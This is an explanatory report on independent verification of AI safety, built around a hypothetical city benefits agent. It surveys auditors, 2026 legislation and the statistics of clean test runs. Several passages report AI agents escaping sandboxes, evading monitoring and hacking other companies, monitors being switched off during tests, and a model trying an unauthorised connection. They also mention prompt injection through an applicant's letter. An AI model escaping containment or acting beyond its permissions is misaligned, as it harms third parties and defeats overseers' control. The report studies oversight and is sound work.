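# Independent verification of AI safety in cyber defence, the economy and public services

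## What it means to verify an AI safety claim independently

Independent verification of AI safety means that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims about the safety of an AI system. The checker should not stand to gain from the result. A safety claim is a statement about a system or its developer that evidence could support or refute, such as "the model stays within its permissions". Financial auditors, aircraft inspectors and product-testing laboratories do comparable work in older industries. People in AI have borrowed much of their verification vocabulary from these industries, but they use the words loosely.

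In a hypothetical case, a city buys an AI agent to handle housing benefit claims. The agent reads applications, looks up income records, writes to applicants about missing papers, and approves or refuses claims. The vendor says the agent is safe. The city's benefits office is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and it wants to know whether the vendor is right.

### The system and its paperwork

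A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents as systems that can "automate complex tasks on behalf of users". The difference matters to the city because an agent that gets the eligibility rules wrong can stop an applicant's rent money, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake gives the applicant wrong information.

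The vendor in this case built its agent on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, which was trained by another company, the frontier developer. Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it at one year behind the state of the art on broad tests of ability. Lawmakers prefer things they can count, such as computing power, spending or revenue. The Illinois law of July 2026 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

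The city is relying on two sets of claims, the vendor's about the agent and the developer's about the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. That seems right, because even a scrupulous vendor may not know how the model will react when an applicant uploads a letter containing hidden instructions.

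Frontier developers publish three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's properties and risks and the tests used to assess them. A risk report gives the developer's own assessment, by risk category, of how much danger its models pose. The public version may leave out confidential passages.

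The developer writes all of these documents. They are useful, and a verifier will usually begin with them, but they are incomplete. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit outside testers' methods and sometimes their names. For the benefits office, a further difficulty is that most of this paperwork concerns catastrophe. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), Illinois, for example, requires frameworks to deal with mass casualties and large-scale property damage caused by weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer could follow such a framework fully without considering whether an agent will wrongly refuse a pensioner's claim.

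### Who does the checking

The developer checks first and has the most access. Its staff can inspect the training data, the internal test results and the model itself, but they work for a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification. In the city's case, the vendor's own tests are this kind of check.

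The customer could also act as the verifier. The benefits office can test the agent on a few hundred old benefit claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and it understands those claims far better than any AI company does. But it sees only the agent's inputs and outputs, as any user does. It is also not entirely disinterested, because the officials who signed the contract have a reason to avoid finding that they chose the wrong product.

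Other outsiders work by invitation or for a fee. The two best known are METR, a nonprofit research organisation that measures what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm, and Apollo Research, which specialises in studying whether models deceive the people who build and use them. Private auditors are firms paid to examine a company's controls. They have long checked ordinary computer security at AI developers, but their methods for risks specific to AI are much less mature. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

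Whether an invited outsider counts as independent depends a good deal on the contract. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reproduces the terms on which Apollo began work at OpenAI in November 2026. Six people have four months inside the company and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These terms are decent, but an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill for its next visit still has something to lose by being harsh. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, also notes that METR receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades, and Enron's collapse is the usual example of what can happen when an auditor earns too much from one client.

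Government testers don't have to please a client. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body with more than 100 technical staff, tests advanced models and publishes more about its methods than most of its counterparts. The American equivalent is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026, after the Trump administration started calling AI "super intelligence". NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

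Hatheway objects that a centre which works by voluntary agreement, and which presents itself as industry's point of contact in government, is not independent of industry influence. This is a fair objection, although being able to decline a test is different from being able to influence its result. Brundage and colleagues worry that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They propose that private auditors do most of the work while public authorities set the rules and punish bad audits, much as in finance. This matters little for the city, because errors in housing benefit fall well outside CAISSI's stated focus.

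### Five kinds of check

After choosing a verifier, the benefits office must still say what it wants done, because "audit" can mean different things. Brundage and colleagues use the word for an examination that may cover the model, the company and its rules together, whereas an Illinois audit is mainly about whether a company complied. A verifier could in good faith deliver one when the city expected the other.

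An **evaluation** tests the model itself to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Here the verifier might give the agent a thousand closed claims, some with missing papers and some with forged ones, and count the wrong decisions. The verifier might also try to talk the agent into opening another applicant's file. The results are direct evidence of the agent's behaviour, but only in the situations the verifier thought to try, so the system may be capable of worse failures than the evaluation found.

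A **compliance audit** checks whether the developer did what the law or its own published rules require. If the rules promise a security test and a named executive's approval before every update, the auditor asks for the test records and signatures, and may never touch the agent. The advantage of this method is that two competent auditors should reach the same answer. Its weakness is that the audit is only as good as the rules. A company that has promised only to think about safety before releasing a product will pass if it has done so.

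In an **adequacy assessment**, the assessor judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough to keep the risk acceptable. Suppose the security test took place, but it used a hundred tidy applications in English, and a third of the city's claimants write in other languages. The assessor can't look up whether that is enough, so they have to decide and defend their decision. METR has done such work on one of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a copy of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

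Developers have been more willing to promise audits of compliance than of adequacy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published commitments and gave Anthropic 75% for outside review, one of the higher marks. Yet Anthropic's framework at the time limited its regular outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% because they mentioned outside expertise but did not commit to an independent audit. Under a federal discussion draft from June 2026, large developers would twice a year retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge both compliance and adequacy. An IVO is an outside body that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI risks.

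**Certification** turns a conclusion into a mark that others can rely on without reading the evidence. Underwriters Laboratories has done this for consumer products, and manufacturers pay for the mark if buyers avoid goods without one. A certificate would suit the city's purchasing department, but it would soon be out of date because the vendor can replace the model under the agent without changing anything the office sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may mislead within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. The city should also check what a certificate covers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* shows that California's new IVO status, for example, is a credential for the auditor, so it doesn't certify any AI system.

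An **incident investigation** starts from a known harm and traces its causes. If four hundred families miss a payment, for example, investigators use the logs to find out what the AI agent did, why, and who could have stopped it. Much early scrutiny of AI began this way, after journalists or users noticed something wrong. In 2020, Twitter users saw that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it. Although outsiders raised the complaint, Twitter's admission was not independent verification because the company checked its own tool.

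### From invitation to law

People were auditing algorithms long before frontier models existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a booking program that American Airlines extended to other carriers in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. When questioned in a congressional investigation, the airline's president said this was the competitive reason for building it.

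Outside testing of frontier models in 2023 and 2024 was largely at the developers' discretion. They decided whom to invite and negotiated the terms in private, and testers who saw a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks with it. Government institutes in Britain and America also tested models before release, with the developers' cooperation. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but that nobody yet knew which standards to test against. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, an exercise that OpenAI called the first of its kind. A rival has the expertise to do such testing, but it also has an interest in the result.

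Legislators' first attempts to make such checks compulsory failed. California's 2025 frontier AI law passed only after a clause on annual audits was removed. New York dropped a similar clause after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern.

Independent verification of AI safety developed quickly in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 6 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a wider shift from requiring companies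 to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. In September California adopted two laws that create a framework for audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That month leading companies also promised the White House that they would work with "independent auditors", according to the agreement quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

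OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during the summer. In November, the company signed agreements with four research groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The groups are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer, ideally with access like an employee's.

The law still requires less than these events suggest. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 at the earliest, WSGR Data Advisor notes. California regulates auditors but does not require AI companies to hire one, and the White House promises are voluntary. For now, outsiders who examine an American frontier developer closely generally do so with its consent. Even then, their access is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces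 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages.

### The order of work

The benefits office first rewrites the claim "the agent is safe" so that evidence could prove it wrong. It could start with "The agent never refuses a complete claim without an officer's approval." The office then finds out what the law requires of the developer, the vendor and the city, since some of the evidence may already exist. Next it chooses a verifier and agrees in writing what the verifier may see. This has to happen before testing, because a verifier who can only type questions into the finished product can't find out what the monitoring logs contain. The verifier tests the model and audits the companies behind it, then watches the agent handle real claims at the benefits office, alongside the caseworkers whose job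 is to catch its mistakes.

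## Why legislators want outside checks as AI takes on more work

The benefits office wants an outside check because it is about to trust a single AI agent with people's rent. American legislators have been making the same argument on a larger scale, and two senators raised it with the White House in autumn 2026.

### Two letters from the Senate

Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds is a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity. On October 13 they wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs the White House task force on AI, and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The senators asked for "a coordinated national response around standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong,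 Coordinated Approach*. They wrote that AI systems had become far better at finding software flaws, running code and operating on their own. Companies and researchers were also examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments for tests), evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly.

The senators want CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to test advanced models for serious national security risks. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they also want universities, research organisations and private companies to do this testing, because developers and a few auditors of their choosing now do almost all of it. They also want standards for the places where developers build and test their models,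 with protections against agents "taking actions beyond their intended permissions", a risk very close to the one the city wants to check for in its own agent.

Six days earlier, Cantwell had used her own framework to explain what she meant by auditing. NIST would write standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The auditors would therefore only check compliance, and NIST would make the harder judgement about how safe is safe enough. The framework is not yet a bill. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee.

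She and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on November 18, this time warning that attackers were using AI to find and exploit software weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026), they asked for defensive AI tools and for security standards for autonomous agents, and wrote that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy".

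Both letters are mostly about what AI can now do, and much less about how much work people have given it. A more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong, even if only one laboratory has it, but an agent that isn't especially capable can also do a lot of damage if it is widely used, because it makes the same mistake in so many places. The city's agent is of this second kind, while much of the legislators' evidence is about more capable agents.

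### The argument and who makes it

Pieced together from what these and other legislators have said, the case for outside checks has four premises:

1. The more people rely on an AI system, the more harm the same flaw does.
2. Developers have reasons to overstate how safe their systems are, and they hold most of the evidence.
3. Outsiders can find problems that developers miss or leave out.
4. Finding those problems is worth what the checks cost.

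Legislators tend to assert one or two of these and take the rest for granted.

In September 2026, ten House members of both parties came close to the point about reliance when they wrote to the House leadership asking for laws to reduce the risk to critical infrastructure, the financial system and other institutions that Americans depend on. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports the letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs, also began its analysis of the state's auditing bill with the spread of AI across "high-impact sectors". But the committee considered the lack of an audit requirement more serious than before because industry and other governments increasingly support such requirements, which is a good reason to expect a bill to pass but has no bearing on whether the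 harm is growing.

The most common reason legislators give is that they don't trust developers to vouch for their own systems. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," the Democratic representative Lori Trahan wrote, according to CFO Dive. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, based the VET AI Act on this concern. The bill would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Cantwell told a Senate hearing in July that the country needed a system other than self-certification.

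Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's bill, wanted standards from "independent, third-party experts and academics who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who is drafting a Senate bill with the Republican leader John Thune, would have companies work with government experts to verify and test their models, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

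The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require audits of large frontier developers, mostly say that its burden will be tolerable. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by his office, Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte promises oversight that does not undermine innovation, and his colleague Scott Franklin points out that the bill would apply only to a handful of companies with very large research budgets.

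Some of these legislators also have a motive unrelated to whether audits work. Obernolte and Trahan want one national standard to replace a patchwork of state laws. So does Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, who has also said that he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. McNerney favoured state action. When the governor signed his bill, McNerney said that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Support for a bill that includes audits is therefore weak evidence of belief in audits. A company, for example, might accept audits to avoid fifty sets of state rules.

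### One flaw, many uses

The claim about reliance rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the city's agent misreads a certain kind of pay slip and so wrongly refuses one claim in 100,000. This error rate is invented, and it stays the same in every row of this table.

| Claims handled | Wrongful refusals to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |
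| 100 million | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The middle column is the failure rate *p* multiplied by the number of uses *n*, and the last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This flaw would probably never hurt anyone in a small town, but it would harm a thousand people in a national benefits system.

By the same arithmetic, a pilot of 1,000 claims would miss the flaw 99 times out of 100. Even if a pilot of that size had no failures, the true failure rate could be about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 300,000 wrongful refusals in a hundred million claims. A vendor could honestly report a clean pilot and be badly wrong about what would happen at scale.

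Rare failures are as hard for an outside verifier to find as they are for the developer. Either would have to run about 300,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure at least once. Greater reliance on AI is therefore a reason for more checking, but whether someone other than the developer should do it depends on the argument's other premises.

So far the failures have been scattered. Suppose that fifty cities use agents built on the same model, and that each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a fault that stops it processing claims. If the faults are unrelated, one city's agent fails about every three weeks, and neighbouring cities can lend caseworkers. The chance of ten or more cities failing on the same day is roughly one in a hundred billion billion. If the fault is instead in the shared model, all fifty agents stop at once, about once every 1,000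 days.

If fifty cities have the same average number of failures whether they share one AI model or use separate ones, the shared model probably still does more harm. When it fails, it fails in every city on the same day, so no neighbours can help and families in all fifty cities wait for the same repair crew. Vendors are likely to advertise the average failure rate, which doesn't reflect this difference. However, a shared model needs only one thorough check, and one repair fixes it everywhere, so the cities could split the cost.

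Relying more on an AI agent can increase the harm from its flaws and still reduce harm overall, because the people it replaces also make mistakes. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of claims and the agent only 1%, then moving a million claims to the agent spares 10,000 people a wrongful refusal. But I think somebody still has to establish that the agent's error rate really is 1%.

 It does mean that "AI is taking on more work" is no cause for alarm by itself.

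The events around the senators' November letter fit this premise less well than they seem to. The letter came after a week in which US air travel halted, Microsoft's email went down and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with its banking services. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI could be to blame, citing someone in the technology industry whom he would not name. Freedom Bunker reports that the transportation secretary saw "no possible way" that the aviation agency's AI planning platform had played a part, and that the trouble began with a router upgrade at a remote radio site in Arkansas. The flight stoppage does show many people depending on one component, but that component was a router, not an AI system. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade. JPMorgan said it had no evidence of a cyber cause, which does not rule out other causes.

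The senators' own list of incidents is better evidence, though mixed. AI found flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, and government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after the flaws became public. This shows how many systems a flaw in widely used software can affect. An audit of an AI developer would not have removed the flaws, but the case does support the senators' request for defensive tools. The senators also cited rogue AI disrupting banking services, which would support the point about reliance only if the banks had depended on that AI. If it attacked them from outside, the incident is evidence about capability.

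### What developers know and what they disclose

When introducing the VET AI Act, Sen. Hickenlooper's office complained that AI companies make claims about their training, safety exercises and risk management "without any external verification". That is too strong for late 2026, since METR, Apollo and the government institutes have all examined some frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the more defensible argument that safety claims rest either on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected.

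Chris Painter, president of METR, one of those assessors, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI invited it to. Johnson reports that OpenAI tightly controls who may see its unreleased models and that nondisclosure agreements restrict what researchers can say about some of their findings. A developer in that position can leave a flattering impression without lying. OpenAI and Anthropic also have money at stake, since both filed in June to sell shares to the public.

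To make the case for outside checks, legislators usually point to July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of cybersecurity tests and hacked other companies. Staff at both firms did not notice at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ten House members wrote that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and concluded that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting".

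The July incidents, however, mainly show ignorance rather than overstatement, and the two require different checks. A verifier can catch an overstated claim by comparing it with the company's records. If the company has made an honest mistake, its records will contain the same mistake, so the verifier has to check the raw logs or run a new test. Even the logs may not settle the question, because, as Painter told Congress, other AI systems now do much of the monitoring of AI.

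In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI citing a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). If a company tells the public that it monitors its tests, an outsider could check that claim fairly easily by asking whether the monitor was on.

The senators' figure of tens of thousands of incidents needs care because people were "examining" the incidents and had not necessarily confirmed them, and because the category ranges from escaping a sandbox to "taking other unexpected actions". Johnson says OpenAI's staff may have missed hundreds of incidents, and possibly tens of thousands. Hundreds would be enough to support the argument for outside checks if they were serious.

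McNerney's evidence is weaker. When his bill was signed on September 9, he said that people had learned "just this week" that AI posed real threats to humanity. He was probably referring to accusations by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that his employer and OpenAI were racing ahead irresponsibly. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. Warnings from insiders are a good reason to investigate further, but they are not test results, and no auditor could confirm a probability like Hubinger's.

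The companies disclosed the July break-outs themselves, and Anthropic found its own in an internal review. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), and Anthropic has proposed compulsory evaluation by outsiders who could publish their disagreements with the company. These actions suggest that the developers are not just trying to protect secrets. Still, the public learned of these incidents because two companies chose to disclose them, and another company might not.

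### What an outsider adds

Outsiders have a respectable record of finding faults in older and simpler systems. Besides the airline booking program and Twitter's cropping tool, the California committee cites COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in its predictions that remained after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. By the committee's account, the program rated Black people 77% more likely to reoffend than white people. COMPAS is a much better example of harm through reliance than anything in the senators' letters, because it caused harm while being used as an ordinary tool.

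The senators' November letter describes a newer case. Cohere, an AI company in Toronto, was testing Qwen, a model from a Chinese developer, when the model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. The episode shows a company finding something odd in a model it did not make, though Cantwell and Rounds noted that it does not establish deliberate malice.

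None of these outsiders had a legal mandate to audit, and some of them needed little more than the system's outputs. The California committee doubts that outputs will be enough for complicated systems. It observes that anyone can check whether a calculator adds correctly, but that it is nearly impossible for an outsider to work out how much weight a college admissions algorithm gave to essays, grades and activities. Past successes therefore give some reason to expect outside checks to help, but only if the checkers can see more than a customer can.

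It is also unclear whether auditors know how to do the job. Technology trade associations opposed McNerney's bill, and the immaturity of the field is one of the better arguments against compulsory audits. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which is that the duties it lists depend on one another and on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. For example, an auditor cannot check compliance with a standard that nobody has written.

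How mature AI testing methods need to be depends on the consequences of a bad result. In 2024, Anthropic argued that people would have to learn by building a prototype testing regime and seeing what happened. That is persuasive when those consequences are minor, as with a voluntary assessment whose findings the company can dispute in public. It is less persuasive for the compulsory testing that Amodei called for in June 2026. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Under that system, a method that often raises false alarms can block safe models, and one that often misses real dangers gives a false sense of security.

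Other critics agree that outsiders should check AI models but object to using private testers. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told the July hearing that testing before release was the government's role, because it already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. He said the country does not answer major safety and security concerns with paperwork in any other field, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. An aide to Cantwell's committee later suggested a sensible division of labour. National security experts would test whether a model can help to design a biological or nuclear weapon, and private testers might check, for example, whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments.

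CAISSI, the government's own AI testing centre, receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). The White House has since asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that officials could now soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

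Government decisions about AI can also be opaque. In June, federal officials and Anthropic negotiated the end of export controls on the company's Mythos 5 model over eighteen days, out of public view. Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) accepts that the security concerns may have been real, but warns that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions also do harm. Private testers who depend on the developer and public testers who depend on the White House are both open to pressure, but from different sources, which is a fair argument for using both, as Cantwell and Rounds propose. Both will also be short of resources. Hatheway notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

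### Whether compulsory checks are worth the cost

The sponsors of these bills have published promises about cost but no estimates, though the calculation they need is simple. In the city example, again with invented numbers, there might be a 5% chance that the agent has a serious flaw the vendor has missed, a 40% chance that the verifier finds such a flaw if it exists, and a 50% chance that the vendor then repairs it properly. The check would then have a 1% chance (5% × 40% × 50%) of preventing the harm. If the check costs $500,000, it pays for itself when the harm at stake exceeds $50 million.

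Spread over a hundred million claims, $50 million is 50 cents a claim. Over a million claims it is $50, and over a thousand it is $50,000, which is more than any housing benefit error is likely to cost. Reliance matters because the same check, with the same modest odds of success, can be well worth the money for a national system but not for a village.

The 50% chance of a repair matters as much as the other figures. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If the vendor repairs nothing and the city keeps using the agent, the $500,000 buys a report that has no chance of preventing harm. A clean report could make matters worse if the city took it as a reason to do without its caseworkers. On the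 other hand, a vendor who expects an inspection may take more care beforehand, a benefit the calculation above omits.

Opponents can reply that existing law already pushes vendors to look for their mistakes. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to work through regulators who know their own sectors, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force, has pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. This objection is strong for many everyday harms, because a housing regulator knows what a wrongful refusal looks like and a vendor that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them.

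But liability applies only after the damage is done, and victims must first find out that an AI system caused their loss, then prove it with evidence that the developer holds. For the largest harms, no company could pay the full damages. Kupor does not seem to think that liability is enough either. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says that the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work, and he suggests outside auditors who report to company boards, with officials able to verify compliance. So an administration that opposes broad AI regulation accepts much of the case for independent verification, but has not agreed to make it compulsory. Its September accord with leading companies imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

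Mandatory checks have drawbacks beyond the auditor's fee. A check before release delays the release, and Kupor argues that if America slows down, its adversaries will carry on. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns of "regulatory moats", rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and of auditors who come to serve the industry they inspect. Franklin proposes covering only the developers that spend the most, which addresses the concern about small developers fairly well.

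The bills are a poor match for the argument that AI is taking on more work. That argument concerns banks, hospitals and benefits offices, and errors that are individually small but very numerous. The FRONTIER Act, like the Illinois law, addresses catastrophic risk from a handful of developers, and its audits would not cover errors such as misread pay slips. Cantwell's framework does have a separate part on AI in "consequential decisions", and Bogen's organisation has complained that industry proposals aimed at catastrophe may miss harms to civil rights. Legislators who argue for checks because people rely on AI will need to require checks of the systems people rely on, in the places where they use them.

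## Turning a safety claim into something that can be checked

A verifier can't check whether a system "is safe" until someone has said what would count as unsafe. The benefits office started with "The agent never refuses a complete claim without an officer's approval." This is a good start because a single refusal letter sent without approval would prove it false. But it is unclear whether leaving a claim pending for five months counts as refusing it. An officer might also approve a refusal that was wrong. And testing could find a violation, but it couldn't prove that the agent will never commit one.

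The office might add a second safety claim: "Between January and June, version 4.2 of the agent will recommend refusing fewer than 1 in 100 eligible claims, counting any claim left undecided for 30 days as a refusal." This is clumsier than the first, but a verifier could check it.

### Five things "safe" can mean

A vendor who calls a product safe may be making any of five kinds of claim, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

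The vendor may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. To check this, skilled people have to try hard to make the model succeed, with good tools, plenty of time and the safeguards switched off. Such claims are very hard to establish. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that one reproduced success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a string of failures is almost as likely from a model that has the ability and seldom shows it as from one that lacks it. Testers can make their results more informative by first trying their methods on a model known to have the ability. If they can't make that model succeed either, their failure with the new model is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

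If a model has a dangerous ability, the safety claim is usually that safeguards stop people from using it. The city might claim, for example, that its agent ignores instructions hidden in an applicant's uploaded letter. To check this, the verifier tests the whole product with its safeguards on, using attackers who know how those safeguards work. The verifier also measures false alarms, because a filter that blocks every letter would pass any attack test.

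"The agent stays within its permissions" is a claim about how the agent behaves when it is unsupervised and nobody is attacking it. An agent that can open a stranger's file may never do so, or may do so one night in a thousand, when a document is missing. The verifier needs long runs in a realistic copy of the office's systems, plus logs from real use, and somebody has to check the logs for actions that nobody requested.

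Checking a claim about the company, such as that it monitors every internal test, requires records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or organisation by tests of one part. They add that a model can do harm even if the developer only uses it internally.

Finally, the vendor may be claiming that the system the verifier checked is the one now in use, which is easy to forget to check. The evidence includes version numbers in the logs, a digital fingerprint of the model's files, and a fixed set of old claims that the office reruns every week to see whether the answers have changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists model updates outside the owner's control among the reasons that traditional safety engineering doesn't fit AI well.

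### How much a clean test proves

The city's figure of 1 in 100 is a claim about a rate, and simple mathematics shows how much testing it needs. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A verifier who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be, and so looks for the value at which a clean result would have been a 5% fluke:

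(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They credit it to Hanley. The formula works for samples of more than about 30.

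| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Chance that 300 runs look clean if the rate is exactly this high |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97% |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.7% |

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, this supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, 300 runs without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

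A single failure raises the number of runs needed for "below 1%" to about 475. The verifier also has to see every run. If a vendor tests twenty versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete 300 runs without a failure, and the vendor could submit only that one.

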